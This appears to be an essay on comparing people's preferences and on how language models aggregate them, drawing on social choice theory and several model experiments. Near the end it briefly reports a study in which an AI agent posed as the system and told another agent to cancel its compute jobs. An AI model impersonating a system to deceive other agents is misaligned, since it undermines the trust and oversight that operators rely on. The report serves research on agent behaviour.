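B beats A in a majority vote, 60 percent to 40. But more voters grade A Excellent (40 percent to 36), and fewer grade A Inadequate (24 percent to 30). Laraki holds that any good method must elect A. That conclusion depends on the common language, in which one voter's "Excellent" is interchangeable with another's. If the 36 percent who call B excellent are hard to impress and the 40 percent who call A excellent are not, the case for A is much weaker.

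Their own method is *majority judgment*. Each candidate's *majority-grade* is the median of their grades, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins. If two candidates tie, the rule removes one copy of the majority-grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ. Morreau and Weymark note that the method relies only on comparisons of levels.

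Here is one way to put the flatmates' words into a language with five grades: great, good, fine, tolerable and unbearable.

| | x (party) | y (dinner) | z (quiet night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | great | good | fine |
| Ben | good | fine | fine |
| Cal | unbearable | tolerable | fine |
| Majority-grade | good | fine | fine |

The party wins. The dinner and the quiet night tie at "fine", so the rule removes one "fine" from each. This leaves the dinner with "good" and "tolerable", and the lower grade counts. The quiet night still has two grades of "fine", so it comes second.

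Balinski and Laraki tried the method on voters during the French presidential election of 2007. In three voting precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris, they asked people who had just voted to grade all twelve candidates as well. French schools use five of the six grades, from Excellent down to Poor, and the sixth was "to Reject". The voters returned 1,733 valid ballots, and most voters needed only about a minute. The centrist François Bayrou came first with a majority-grade of Good, although he had come third in the official vote in the same precincts.

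This shows that a large electorate can use a set of grades, but not that the voters meant the same things by them. Only 52 percent gave anyone an Excellent. The highest grade was Very Good for another 37 percent and Good for 9 percent. The ballots don't show whether someone whose highest grade is Good has a low opinion of all twelve politicians, or has the same opinions as a neighbour who wrote Excellent but grades more strictly.

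Some critics doubt that voters attach the same meanings to grades. Laraki replies that two grades of Excellent have much more in common than two first places, because two voters who rank the same candidate first may think that candidate anything from excellent to mediocre. This is a good reason to prefer grades to rankings, but the original argument depends on grades having an absolute meaning, which is a stronger claim.

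### Merit and satisfaction

Balinski and Laraki also warn against reading a grade as a utility, and in their 2007 paper they insist that the two are unrelated. A judge may dislike a wine but grade it highly for its merits, or enjoy a wine but mark it down for its faults. Their 2011 paper gives the example of the many left-wing voters who detested Jacques Chirac but were delighted to see him crush the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002. Their satisfaction depended on who his opponent was, but their opinion of Chirac's merits did not have to.

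The warning limits how an LLM aggregator can use the argument. If Ana and Cal were judging wine and both called a bottle "very good", they would be agreeing about the wine, but they wouldn't necessarily enjoy it equally. When Cal calls a party unbearable, he is describing what it would be like for him. Balinski and Laraki think this sort of satisfaction is too complex and too dependent on circumstances to serve as the input to a practical decision method. No rulebook defines "unbearable", either. Their argument therefore supports comparing judgments made under shared standards, and a model that uses it to equate two people's feelings goes beyond what they argued.

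A speaker may also call an option good for reasons other than his own well-being. Cal might write that a party is "a great idea" because the others deserve one, and still dread it. A model would then be wrong to treat his praise as a measure of his own well-being.

### An understated speaker and an emphatic one

Suppose Ben moves out and Bea moves in. She has the same tastes as Ben and as much at stake in each decision, so her utilities for the party, the dinner and the quiet night are also 6, 5 and 4. But Bea is more reserved, so she calls a 5 or 6 "fine" and a 4 "tolerable", whereas Ben calls a 6 "good" and a 4 or 5 "fine".

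| | x (party) | y (dinner) | z (quiet night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | great | good | fine |
| Bea | fine | fine | tolerable |
| Cal | unbearable | tolerable | fine |
| Majority-grade | fine | fine | fine |

All three options now tie at "fine", so the rule removes one "fine" from each. That leaves the party with "great" and "unbearable". Its next grade is "unbearable", so it comes last. The dinner and the quiet night both have "tolerable" as their next grade. Once that is removed too, the dinner has a "good" left and the quiet night a "fine", so the dinner wins. With Ben in the flat, the ranking was party, quiet night, dinner. With Bea it is reversed, though nobody's interests have changed. Majority voting would still choose the party, because Bea, like Ben, prefers it to the dinner, even though she calls both "fine".

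The median gives some protection against emphatic speakers. In the original flat, Cal could have called the party "tolerable" instead of "unbearable" and its majority-grade would still have been "good". Balinski and Laraki prove more generally that a judge whose grade is already below the final one can't reduce the final grade by giving a lower one. This limits the effect of exaggeration at the extremes, but it doesn't help when the person in the middle uses words differently.

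They could fairly reply that the method's main condition isn't met, because Ben and Bea don't share a common language. Friends choosing what to do on a Friday haven't agreed on a scale. According to the 2007 paper, how to define a common language in general is an open question that will probably take experiments to answer. In one of its trials, at a wine competition near Bordeaux, 97 percent of the judges' grades fell into three of the five available levels, and a preliminary evaluation recommended a longer scale.

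### Scales and their interpretation

Morreau and Weymark define a scale as a set of grades, an order from best to worst, and an *interpretation* that fixes what each grade means. People who share a scale therefore agree on those meanings. Self-reports of pain and the Mohs scale of mineral hardness both use the numbers from 1 to 10, but a 7 for pain is unrelated to a 7 for hardness. Different people may have different scales, as Ben and Bea do.

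They find it plausible that people who use the same grades will come to understand them in the same way, as Balinski and Laraki claim. But they point out that Balinski and Laraki's formal theory contains only the grades and their order, so the claim is hard to state precisely within the theory.

Morreau and Weymark's main example shows why the interpretation matters even if everyone shares it. Two people would have utilities of 40 and 70 under option x, and 50 each under option y. The decision rule adds utilities unless someone falls below a minimum acceptable level under either option, in which case it switches to maximin. They suggest life expectancy as an application, so suppose the numbers are years of life and the minimum is 25. Nobody falls below it, so x wins by 110 to 100.

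Now suppose everyone's life expectancy halves, to 20 and 35 years under x and 25 each under y. The first person would be below the minimum under x, so the rule switches to maximin and picks y. Finally, suppose someone rewrites the new figures in half-years.

| | x | y | Minimum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | x |
| Halved lives, in years | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | y |
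| Halved lives, in half-years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | y |

The last row has the same utilities as the first because the fall in well-being and the change of unit cancel out, but the right choice is different. A social welfare functional takes only utilities as input, so it must rank x and y the same way in both rows.

People may describe their lives in the same words after their lives get worse, if their standards have fallen too. Suppose the heating fails in a shared flat and every evening there becomes half as pleasant. Over the same winter, the flatmates lower their standards and start to call an evening "good" that they would once have called "tolerable". Their messages could then match last year's word for word. A model given only those messages would have no basis for changing its recommendation, even if its rule was meant to put the worst-off person first once evenings got bad enough.

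Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the scales part of the input. The rule then has to give the same ranking when someone only converts the numbers, including the minimum level, to a new scale, but it may give a different ranking when well-being changes and the numbers stay the same. They don't say how to determine anyone's scale. Their theory requires only "that some interpretation has been adopted", and they note that economists have paid little attention to interpreting utilities, partly because there is no consensus on what well-being is.

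Much of an LLM aggregator's work is interpreting how strong a preference each person's words express. If Bea once described the best party of her life as "fine, actually", a model that has seen the message has some evidence about her scale. A model that has seen only her grades for Friday must assume a scale, and the easiest assumption is that she uses the same one as everyone else.

### Whether there is a fact to get right

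Suppose a model has plenty of such evidence and concludes that Cal would lose more from a party than Ana would gain. Economists have traditionally denied that anyone could establish this. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

List separates the question of whether evidence settles interpersonal comparisons from the question of whether they are possible at all, which this view treats as one. A claim is *underdetermined* if all the evidence is consistent with both it and a rival claim. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about which of the two is correct.

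The distinction comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation fits everything the speakers do if the linguist suitably adjusts other entries in the dictionary. Quine thought no further fact would decide between them. People still translate successfully because they have conventions for choosing among the translations that fit.

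List argues that utility is similar. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that if this were so in every respect, we could never discover the difference. Everything Ana and Cal say and do is compatible with Cal being a thousand times more sensitive than Ana, provided that he also shows a thousandth as much of what he feels. To rule this out, we have to assume that people convert utility into words and behaviour in the same way. List describes three attitudes to this assumption.

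A realist thinks the premise is true, perhaps because the same bodily states correspond to the same utilities in everyone. On this view, the model's comparison is an estimate that can be wrong and that better evidence about Cal and Ana could improve.

A pragmatist accepts the premise as good scientific practice. The economist John Harsanyi argued that if two people behave alike in all relevant observable respects, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". On this view the comparison is a *convention*, like assuming that another English speaker means the same thing by "rabbit" as we do. List would keep such a convention only as long as it fits what we observe. Ben and Bea make the same choices and would presumably look equally happy at a party, so the simplest account is that they feel the same and talk differently. Harsanyi's principle therefore favours correcting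 for Bea's reserve rather than assuming that the same words express equally strong preferences. But a model that has only their words lacks the evidence to decide whether to make this correction.

A sceptic rejects the premise because "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all", a phrase List quotes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If the sceptic is right, the model's comparison has no basis, even if the model read the messages well.

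List concludes that comparisons are possible even if they are indeterminate, because we can choose between the rival accounts for good reasons that aren't purely empirical. These reasons are simplicity, as in Harsanyi's argument, and the kind of stipulation the flatmates made about sleepless nights and perfect evenings. A comparison that depends on such a stipulation is at least partly a value judgment, so someone who rejects the value can reject the comparison without disputing anything about Cal's or Ana's feelings.

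Davidson also proposed that understanding other people already gives us a basis for comparing them, because we can't interpret their behaviour without projecting some of our own mental states onto them (Gandjour, 2024, *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*). If that is right, a model that reads "unbearable" as a strong aversion has already begun to compare. The philosopher Ruth Weintraub objected that this only requires us to give everyone a utility scale of the same length, which leaves out how intense their preferences are. Mauro Rossi tried to repair the proposal with a principle of similarity, under which people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences. Gandjour replies that a full account also has to compare people whose circumstances differ, and the flatmates are an ordinary example.

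### Equal tops and bottoms

All of this assumes that well-being is a feeling that others can only infer. Many economists instead think it consists of having one's preferences satisfied, whatever one feels. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argues that on this view there is a fact about how two people's well-being compares, but that this fact is unacceptable.

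Suppose that Ira and Jill each have the outcome they rank lowest. Neither has any preference satisfied, so on this view neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who says that Jill's worst outcome is worse than Ira's is using some other idea of well-being, such as pain. The same goes for their best outcomes. So if each person's preferences fit a utility scale with a top and a bottom, the only correct method is to set everyone's top at 1 and bottom at 0, which is called the *zero-one rule*. If we know only the order of each person's preferences, we can compare people only at the very top and the very bottom.

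Defenders of equal ranges, including those of the normalised sum, usually appeal to fairness, but Hausman does not. His scale also covers everything a person has ever conceived of, whereas the normalised sum covers only the available options. Cal's party may be the worst of Friday's three options and still be far above the worst thing he can imagine.

Hausman regards the zero-one rule as ethically implausible. For example, it counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. He takes such results as a reason to give up the view that well-being is preference satisfaction, because morality needs comparisons and this view supplies the wrong ones. Weintraub, in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his arguments that the rule is the only possible one. Weintraub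 adds that other plausible theories of well-being also have trouble meeting Hausman's requirement that a theory permit ethically acceptable comparisons.

If Hausman is right, a model that compares how far people's preferences are satisfied is making a hard estimate, because the messages about Friday contain almost no information about each flatmate's best and worst imaginable lives. A model that instead gives Cal extra weight because he would suffer is estimating something other than preference satisfaction, so it would be a mistake to defend its recommendation as simply giving people what they want.

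### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi tried to keep the preference view and get comparisons from a different kind of preference. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes these *extended preferences*, which are about being a particular person in a state of the world, rather than just about states of the world as ordinary preferences are. An example is preferring being Ana on a quiet night to being Cal at a party. A ranking of such positions already compares different people, so if everyone has the same ranking, we can use it to define who is better off than whom.

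Harsanyi assumed that everyone has the same extended preferences. If so, a model's comparison would be an estimate of what anyone would prefer after fully imagining both positions. Greaves and Lederman note that more recent writers increasingly doubt this assumption. Some people would rather be a poor poet than a rich banker, and others the reverse. If extended preferences differ, we need a rule for combining them into one ranking of who is better off, which is an aggregation problem much like the original one.

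A cautious rule would count one position as at least as good as another only if everybody agrees. Under this rule, almost nobody in a country of any size would count as better or worse off than anybody else, because somebody will disagree about almost every pair of positions. A single person who sees education as a curse would stop us from saying that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

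Greaves and Lederman prove that the trouble is not peculiar to this rule. They ask for two of Arrow's conditions, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, applied here to positions, and for three more:

- If one position is strictly better than a second, and the second strictly better than a third, the first is strictly better than the third.
- The rule treats people alike. It may give Ana's preferences extra weight in judging positions in which someone is Ana, but only if it does the same for everyone else.
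- The rule can handle a wide enough variety of preferences.

Any rule that meets these conditions gives every person a veto over how the positions are ranked. If one person would rather be Cal at the party than Ana on a quiet night, the rule can't rank being Ana as better. The result is close to Arrow's theorem but assumes less, since it allows the ranking to leave some pairs uncompared. Adding information about choices between gambles doesn't remove the veto as long as the independence condition is kept.

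They call the result the Spinelessness Theorem. They know of no good argument for the independence condition in this setting, and recommend that supporters of extended preferences give it up. Without that condition, the comparison between Ana and Cal could also depend on how people rank other positions. A model that compared the two would then be relying on a choice of aggregation rule as well as any facts about what people prefer.

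The Borda count is one rule that violates independence, but Greaves and Lederman see little reason to use it here. Anyone willing to treat places in different people's rankings as comparable could do so with ordinary preferences, without asking who would rather be Cal.

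## How language models turn words into strengths

A model's *word-to-strength mapping* is the strength of preference that its behaviour implies for each intensity word, such as "slightly" or "unbearable". These words can be used to compare people's gains only if each word indicates the same size of gain for everyone. One way to test how consistently a model treats them is to change a single word in a request and record the number the model produces.

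### Ten words for an increase

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, turns words like "slightly" and "drastically" into numbers. The model divided architects' time among three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100 percent. In the simplest condition, an instruction told it that the architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten such words to indicate how much more. The model then set a share for innovation. Tabach ran each version 30 times at the setting that makes the model's answers most repeatable.

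| Tier | Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slightly, marginally | 50% |
| 2 | somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| 3 | moderately | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | considerably, substantially, significantly | 60–70% |
| 6 | drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The tiers follow a standard grammar of English, but Tabach chose most of the words and their order, and has not yet surveyed people to check that order. The model's shares roughly followed it, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between tier and share (1 would be perfect agreement). However, the four weakest words gave exactly the same share in every run, and "moderately" gave less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as advice to be moderate. Tabach did not test a version without an intensity word, so 50 percent may be the model's usual answer to any request for more.

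In a second condition, the instruction also stated the current share, which ranged from 0 to 89 percent. When innovation started at 0 or 5 percent, the stronger words produced shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. At a starting share of 50 percent, the gap was 5 points. At 75 percent, all ten words, including "slightly" and "drastically", produced a median share of 80 percent, an increase of 5 points. Across all starting shares, separate tests found that the starting share explained 78 percent of the variation in the rank order of the results and the word explained 8 percent. The word mattered more than the starting share only when innovation started at 25 percent or less.

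When the share started at 89 percent, the words from "slightly" to "moderately" led to a small increase in all 30 runs. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model took no action in any of the 30 runs and replied in text instead, usually pointing out that the shares had to add up to 100 percent. "Dramatically" led to no action in 29 runs, but "drastically" led to action in 28, usually raising the share to about 91 percent. A considerable increase from 89 percent is impossible, but Tabach's explanation is that "drastically" works like "as much as possible", a request the model can satisfy even when there is little room left.

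These results are evidence against assuming that a model interprets "strongly" as a fixed number of units, although "strongly" was not among the ten words. A model with this mapping might treat Ana's "slightly" and Cal's "somewhat" as equally strong. It might also treat the same word as a large gain for Ana and a small one for Cal if it inferred that Cal's evening was already going well.

It makes sense for the size of gain implied by "significantly" to depend partly on where a person starts, because someone who is already content has less to gain. Under cardinal unit comparability, gains can be compared between people without knowing who is better off. With this dependence, however, the model has to estimate how well off each person is before it can work out the gains.

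The experiment tested one model and no human participants, and it used only requests for increases. Its numbers were shares of working time, not measures of well-being. Tabach cites a 1959 study in which the psychologist Norman Cliff found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. But people given the architects' task might also blur the differences between the ten words.

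A model can also use words consistently without using them well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. Nine models, most of them small, described simulated predictions about topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants by choosing among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They generally chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again. They did worse on calibration, a score that fell when a model called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely", or left some phrases unused. Supplying the correct summary figures didn't solve the problem. The phrases describe probabilities, not preferences, but the same caution applies to an LLM that aggregates preferences. Even if it interprets Cal's "unbearable" the same way ten times, it may not have placed the word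 correctly relative to "could put up with".

### Asking about one person in two ways

Some systems avoid intensity words by asking a model for amounts of money. The model reads a description of what a person wants and estimates how much the person would pay for each option. The system then fits a utility function to these estimates and uses it to choose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any single utility function could reproduce a model's answers about one person.

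They asked two kinds of question. The first was how much the person would pay, at most, for an item such as a flight. For the second, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second item could cost more and still be as good a deal as the first.

Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. If x has price p, y has price q, and U gives the value of each item in dollars, the answer to the second question should be

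[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

In an invented example, Ana is choosing between a fast flight, x, listed at $300 and a slow one, y, listed at $220. Asked about each flight separately, the model estimates that Ana would pay up to $400 for the fast one and $300 for the slow one. The fast flight is then worth $100 more than its price and the slow one $80 more. The slow flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good a deal, so the answer to the second question should be −20. If the model instead answers that the slow flight could cost $30 more, the two methods disagree by $50, or 19 percent of the average listed price, and favour different flights.

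The study used flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's priorities for each. This gave 48 exchange tests like Ana's for each of six models. Ford and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times and compared the averages, allowing for the variation between answers. In the table below, the misfit is the typical error left by the best-fitting utility function, as a percentage of the average listed price. A test fails if the two methods differ by more than chance would explain, and counts as a reversal if they clearly favour different offers.

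| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Failed tests, of 48 | Reversals, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

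No model's answers fitted a single utility function for every description. The misfit was modest for flights and apartments but large for hotels, where the options combined prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 with ratings from half a star to five stars. The three sets of questions had different structures, so the larger misfit for hotels doesn't prove that models understand hotels less well.

A related check compared each model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a chain of offers between them. If moving from the first offer to a middle one is worth $10 and moving from the middle one to the last is worth $15, moving directly from the first to the last should be worth $25. On four such chains, the gap between the direct answer and the sum was larger for every model with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. For GPT-OSS 120B, it grew from 8 percent of the average price with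 2 steps to 36 percent with 16.

People are inconsistent about prices too. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, but they say it would be useful for designers to know whether models are less consistent than the people whose judgments the models stand in for.

Inconsistency about one person carries over to comparisons between people. Suppose Cal is travelling with Ana, and switching to the slow flight would be as bad for him as losing $25. If the model uses its direct answer, Ana gains $30, the total rises by $5, and it recommends switching. If it uses its separate valuations, Ana loses $20, the total falls by $45, and it recommends keeping the fast flight. The recommendation depends on which question about Ana the model answered, even though both travellers' preferences and the rule for combining them stay the same.

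Even if the model's dollar values were perfectly consistent, they would compare Ana's well-being with Cal's only if a dollar mattered equally to both.

### Hedges, emphasis and dialect

Speakers also differ in how they express themselves. Someone as reserved as Bea might write "I think I'd sort of prefer the party". These hedges could mean that her preference is weak, that she is unsure, or that she is being polite.

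Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, measured how models treat hedges in job interviews. They wrote pairs of answers to 100 interview questions. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one included hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models, smaller than the leading ones of the time, scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20 percent lower. (The abstract gives 25.6 percent, roughly the difference as a share of the lower score.) All seven models preferred the confident versions. In the explanations examined for Llama 70B, the model praised clarity in 8 of 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones.

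In an interview, hedging may reflect how well a candidate knows the subject, so some of this gap may be justified. The scores also measured competence, not strength of preference. Still, if an LLM aggregator marked down hedged preferences in the same way, Bea would lose influence because of her manners. Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a marker of gender, citing a study in which female interviewees used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and male interviewees used 20.3. That difference is small, so a penalty for hedging would mainly affect cautious speakers of any gender.

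Medical messages are closer to statements of need. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite patients' messages without changing the clinical content. One version added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", another added expressive words such as "wow" and "really", and others swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a test or other resource. Decisions on the original messages predicted decisions on the rewritten ones better for the students than for the models. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that style and gender influenced the models more than the students.

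Their measure, *mutual information*, makes this conclusion less secure. It records how well one set of decisions predicts another, and it is low whenever the decisions hardly vary. A model that refused home care to every patient in both versions would score zero, even though it never changed a decision. The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended resources, so this uniformity may explain some of their low scores. The measure also doesn't show whether emphatic patients received more care than hesitant ones.

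Dialect can also change how a model reads a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment labels that six models gave to posts in African American English and to their translations into Standard American English. Because translation might itself have altered a post's meaning, the study also translated each post back into African American English and kept only those whose label stayed the same. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of these posts received a different label in Standard American English. A sentiment label is cruder than a strength of preference, but an aggregator that misreads whether someone is pleased will also misjudge how much they gain.

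### Need and its causes

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested need more directly by having 14 models divide $10,000 among requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requests used names that signalled the writers' race and gender, and one paragraph in each gave the cause of the problem. In one set, every writer faced eviction, but the cause varied between being laid off, leaving a job to look for a better one, and losing a job through drinking.

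Writers whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had made a mildly blameworthy choice. Writers in that second group received $691 more than those whose problems had a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Adding that the writer had taken steps to recover raised the amount by another $795. These gaps appeared across models, whether the models rated the requests, ranked them or divided the money.

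The effects of race and gender were much smaller and depended on the format. When requests differed only in the names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the stories differed too, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when they read one request at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when they ranked requests side by side.

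These results make it harder to infer strengths from what a model gives people. Two writers facing the same eviction stand to lose about the same amount, yet the model gives less to the one who lost their job through drinking. This is better explained by the model weighing who deserves help as well as who needs it, as people do in surveys about welfare, than by people who lose their jobs through drinking minding eviction less. An LLM aggregator that favours Cal may likewise be responding to how good his reasons are rather than how large his loss is.

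### Expressed distress

The clearest evidence that a model responds to the strength of expressed feeling comes from an experiment involving only AI agents. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether AI agents act as if they care about one another's welfare. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 could continue its own task or abandon it to help another agent. The researchers wrote five versions of the other agent's message, from no distress to extreme distress, and changed nothing else. Claude stayed on its own task when the distress was moderate or lower. It was extremely likely to help an agent that described itself as "completely stuck" and said it felt like it was failing.

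A second test varied how many other conversations would go unreviewed if Claude stepped in to help. Claude monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another, and the insulted agent said mildly that this upset it. Claude always stepped in when one conversation would go unreviewed, about half the time when 30 would, and 18 percent of the time when 200 would. Its behaviour therefore depended on this number as well as on the distress. These figures come from three conversations that the researchers selected because the number made a difference. In three others, Claude stepped in at least 80 percent of the time at every number tested.

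Neither test shows how Claude would weigh one human's distress against another's. It might take people's distress more seriously than that of AI agents, or suspect people more readily of exaggerating. Cassel and colleagues also caution that the apparent concern could be a general aversion to distressed-sounding text. Labels mattered as well as words. In a different test, Claude shared resources 51 percent of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labeled "Opus 4.8", but only 15 percent of the time with a real Opus 4.8 agent labeled "GPT-5.5".

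### The incentive to exaggerate

If stronger words bring more help, people have a reason to use them. Suppose a model takes the flatmates at their word and adds up their scores. With their original utilities, the dinner wins. Then Ana writes that a party would be the highlight of her year, and the model raises her score for it from 7 to 10. Cal replies that only a quiet night will keep him sane, so the model raises his score for that from 4 to 10. Finally, Ben says he is desperate for a party, and his score for it rises from 6 to 10.

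| Who has exaggerated | Totals for x, y, z | Sum picks | Medians for x, y, z | Median picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13, 14, 12 | y (dinner) | 6, 5, 4 | x (party) |
| Ana | 16, 14, 12 | x (party) | 6, 5, 4 | x (party) |
| Ana and Cal | 16, 14, 18 | z (quiet night) | 6, 5, 4 | x (party) |
| All three | 20, 14, 18 | x (party) | 10, 5, 4 | x (party) |

When the model adds up the numbers, each exaggeration moves the decision to an option that the person exaggerating prefers. By the end, the dinner is in last place, even though it has the highest total on the honest numbers. Anyone who had stayed honest would have lost influence, and the model would have learned little about how much each person cared.

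AI agents that speak for people might try similar tactics. In another of Cassel and colleagues' experiments, agents shared a queue for computing time, and some that couldn't get a place tried to trick others into giving up theirs. One Gemini agent posed as the system and told another agent that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The agents that received such messages generally were not fooled by them. An exaggerated feeling would be harder to detect, because there is no record to check it against.

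Taking the median score for each option, as majority judgment does with grades in a common language, limits the effect of exaggeration. Ana's and Cal's new scores don't change any of the medians. Ben can raise the party's median because his score is the middle one, but only as far as the next score up. If Ana had stayed at 7, the median could not have risen above 7, however high Ben's score was.

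The person in the middle can still change the outcome by wording her preference differently. With Bea in the flat, the dinner won on a tie-break, but the party would have won outright if she had called it "good", as Ben did. A model given only the message couldn't tell whether she was overstating her preference or had stopped understating it.

The protection also depends on the model scoring each person separately. If it reads all three messages together and returns only a recommendation, a dramatic message from Cal could affect how it reads Ana's and Ben's, and nobody could check whether it did.

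Even with separate scores, the median can fail to reflect how much a truthful person likes or dislikes an option. The party's median is 6 whether Cal finds parties unbearable or quite likes them.

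## Which aggregation rules models follow by default

After a model scores every option for every person, it still has to combine the scores. Researchers can study this step separately by giving the model the scores and asking it to choose an option. These prompts contain no intensity words such as "slightly", so differences between models' choices can't come from interpreting those words differently.

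### The highest total or the worst-off person

Du's 1,200 conflicts between the utilitarian sum and maximin came from two such experiments, 600 from each. In the first, the two users' ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The second used real people's film ratings from the MovieLens collection, on a scale from half a star to five stars.

The table shows how often the models' recommendations in these conflict cases matched the sum. Nearly all the others matched maximin. Under "no rule", the users asked for a joint recommendation without saying how to reach it. Under "free choice", they told the model to combine the ratings in any reasonable way and briefly explain its approach.

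| Model | Random ratings, no rule | Random ratings, free choice | Film ratings, no rule | Film ratings, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

When given random ratings and no rule, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like a utilitarian. On film ratings, it was close to evenly split. The two experiments differ in both scale length and rating pattern, and Du doesn't establish which caused the drop.

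Giving the models a free choice moved Claude and Qwen towards the sum in both experiments. GPT moved away from the sum on random ratings and showed no reliable change on film ratings. Models given a free choice were also asked for an explanation, which may account for some of these shifts.

All three models applied either rule perfectly when told to, so mistakes in arithmetic don't explain the differences between them. But their answers varied from run to run, so the percentages describe tendencies rather than fixed policies.

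A mixed result such as Claude's 43.9 percent could come from a model that consistently applies one rule rather than switching between two. Suppose it always counts the lower of the two ratings twice and the higher one once. If one option has ratings of 1 and 9 and another has 4 and 4, the second wins 12 to 11, as it would under maximin. If the first option's ratings are 3 and 9 instead, it wins 15 to 12, as it would under the sum. The model would therefore match the sum in some conflicts and maximin in others. Its rule requires cardinal full comparability, but the sum and maximin do not.

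Each experiment also had 200 sets of ratings in which the users had different favourites but the sum and maximin agreed on a winner. When Du had the users say that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, Claude still recommended an option in 65 percent of these cases, Qwen in 20 percent and GPT in 1 percent. GPT's abstention is reasonable if other acceptable rules would pick a different option.

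### One set of ratings under five rules

One of Du's conflict cases shows how much the other rules matter. When free to choose a method, GPT and Qwen recommended option C in this case, and Claude recommended option D. The full ratings and the results of five rules are below. In the Borda count, first place among five options earns five points, and tied options split the points for their places equally.

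| | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 | C |
| Highest rating | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | D |
| Normalised total | 0.29 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.5 | D |
| Borda points | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4.5 | D |

For the normalised total, the first user's ratings run from 0 to 4, so a 1 becomes 0.25 and a 4 becomes 1. The second user's ratings run from 2 to 9, so a 4 becomes 2/7, or about 0.29, and a 9 becomes 1. Option D then totals 1.29 and option C totals 1.25.

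Claude's choice of D therefore fits maximin, which compares levels between people, but it also fits the normalised sum and the Borda count, which need no comparisons between people as input. The choice of C fits the sum, which compares gains and losses. It also fits the rule that picks the option with the highest single rating, called Most Pleasure in research on group recommendation. That rule compares levels, because it relies on the second user's 9 being higher than the first user's 4.

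Du's figures show which of two winners a model tends to pick, but not which comparability class its behaviour belongs to, because rules from different classes can pick the same winner.

### How models describe their own method

Asking a model which rule it used can give an unreliable answer. In the case above, Claude explained D as the option with the highest minimum, and GPT and Qwen explained C in terms of combined ratings. These explanations fit the models' choices, but explanations were less reliable in a study of smaller models.

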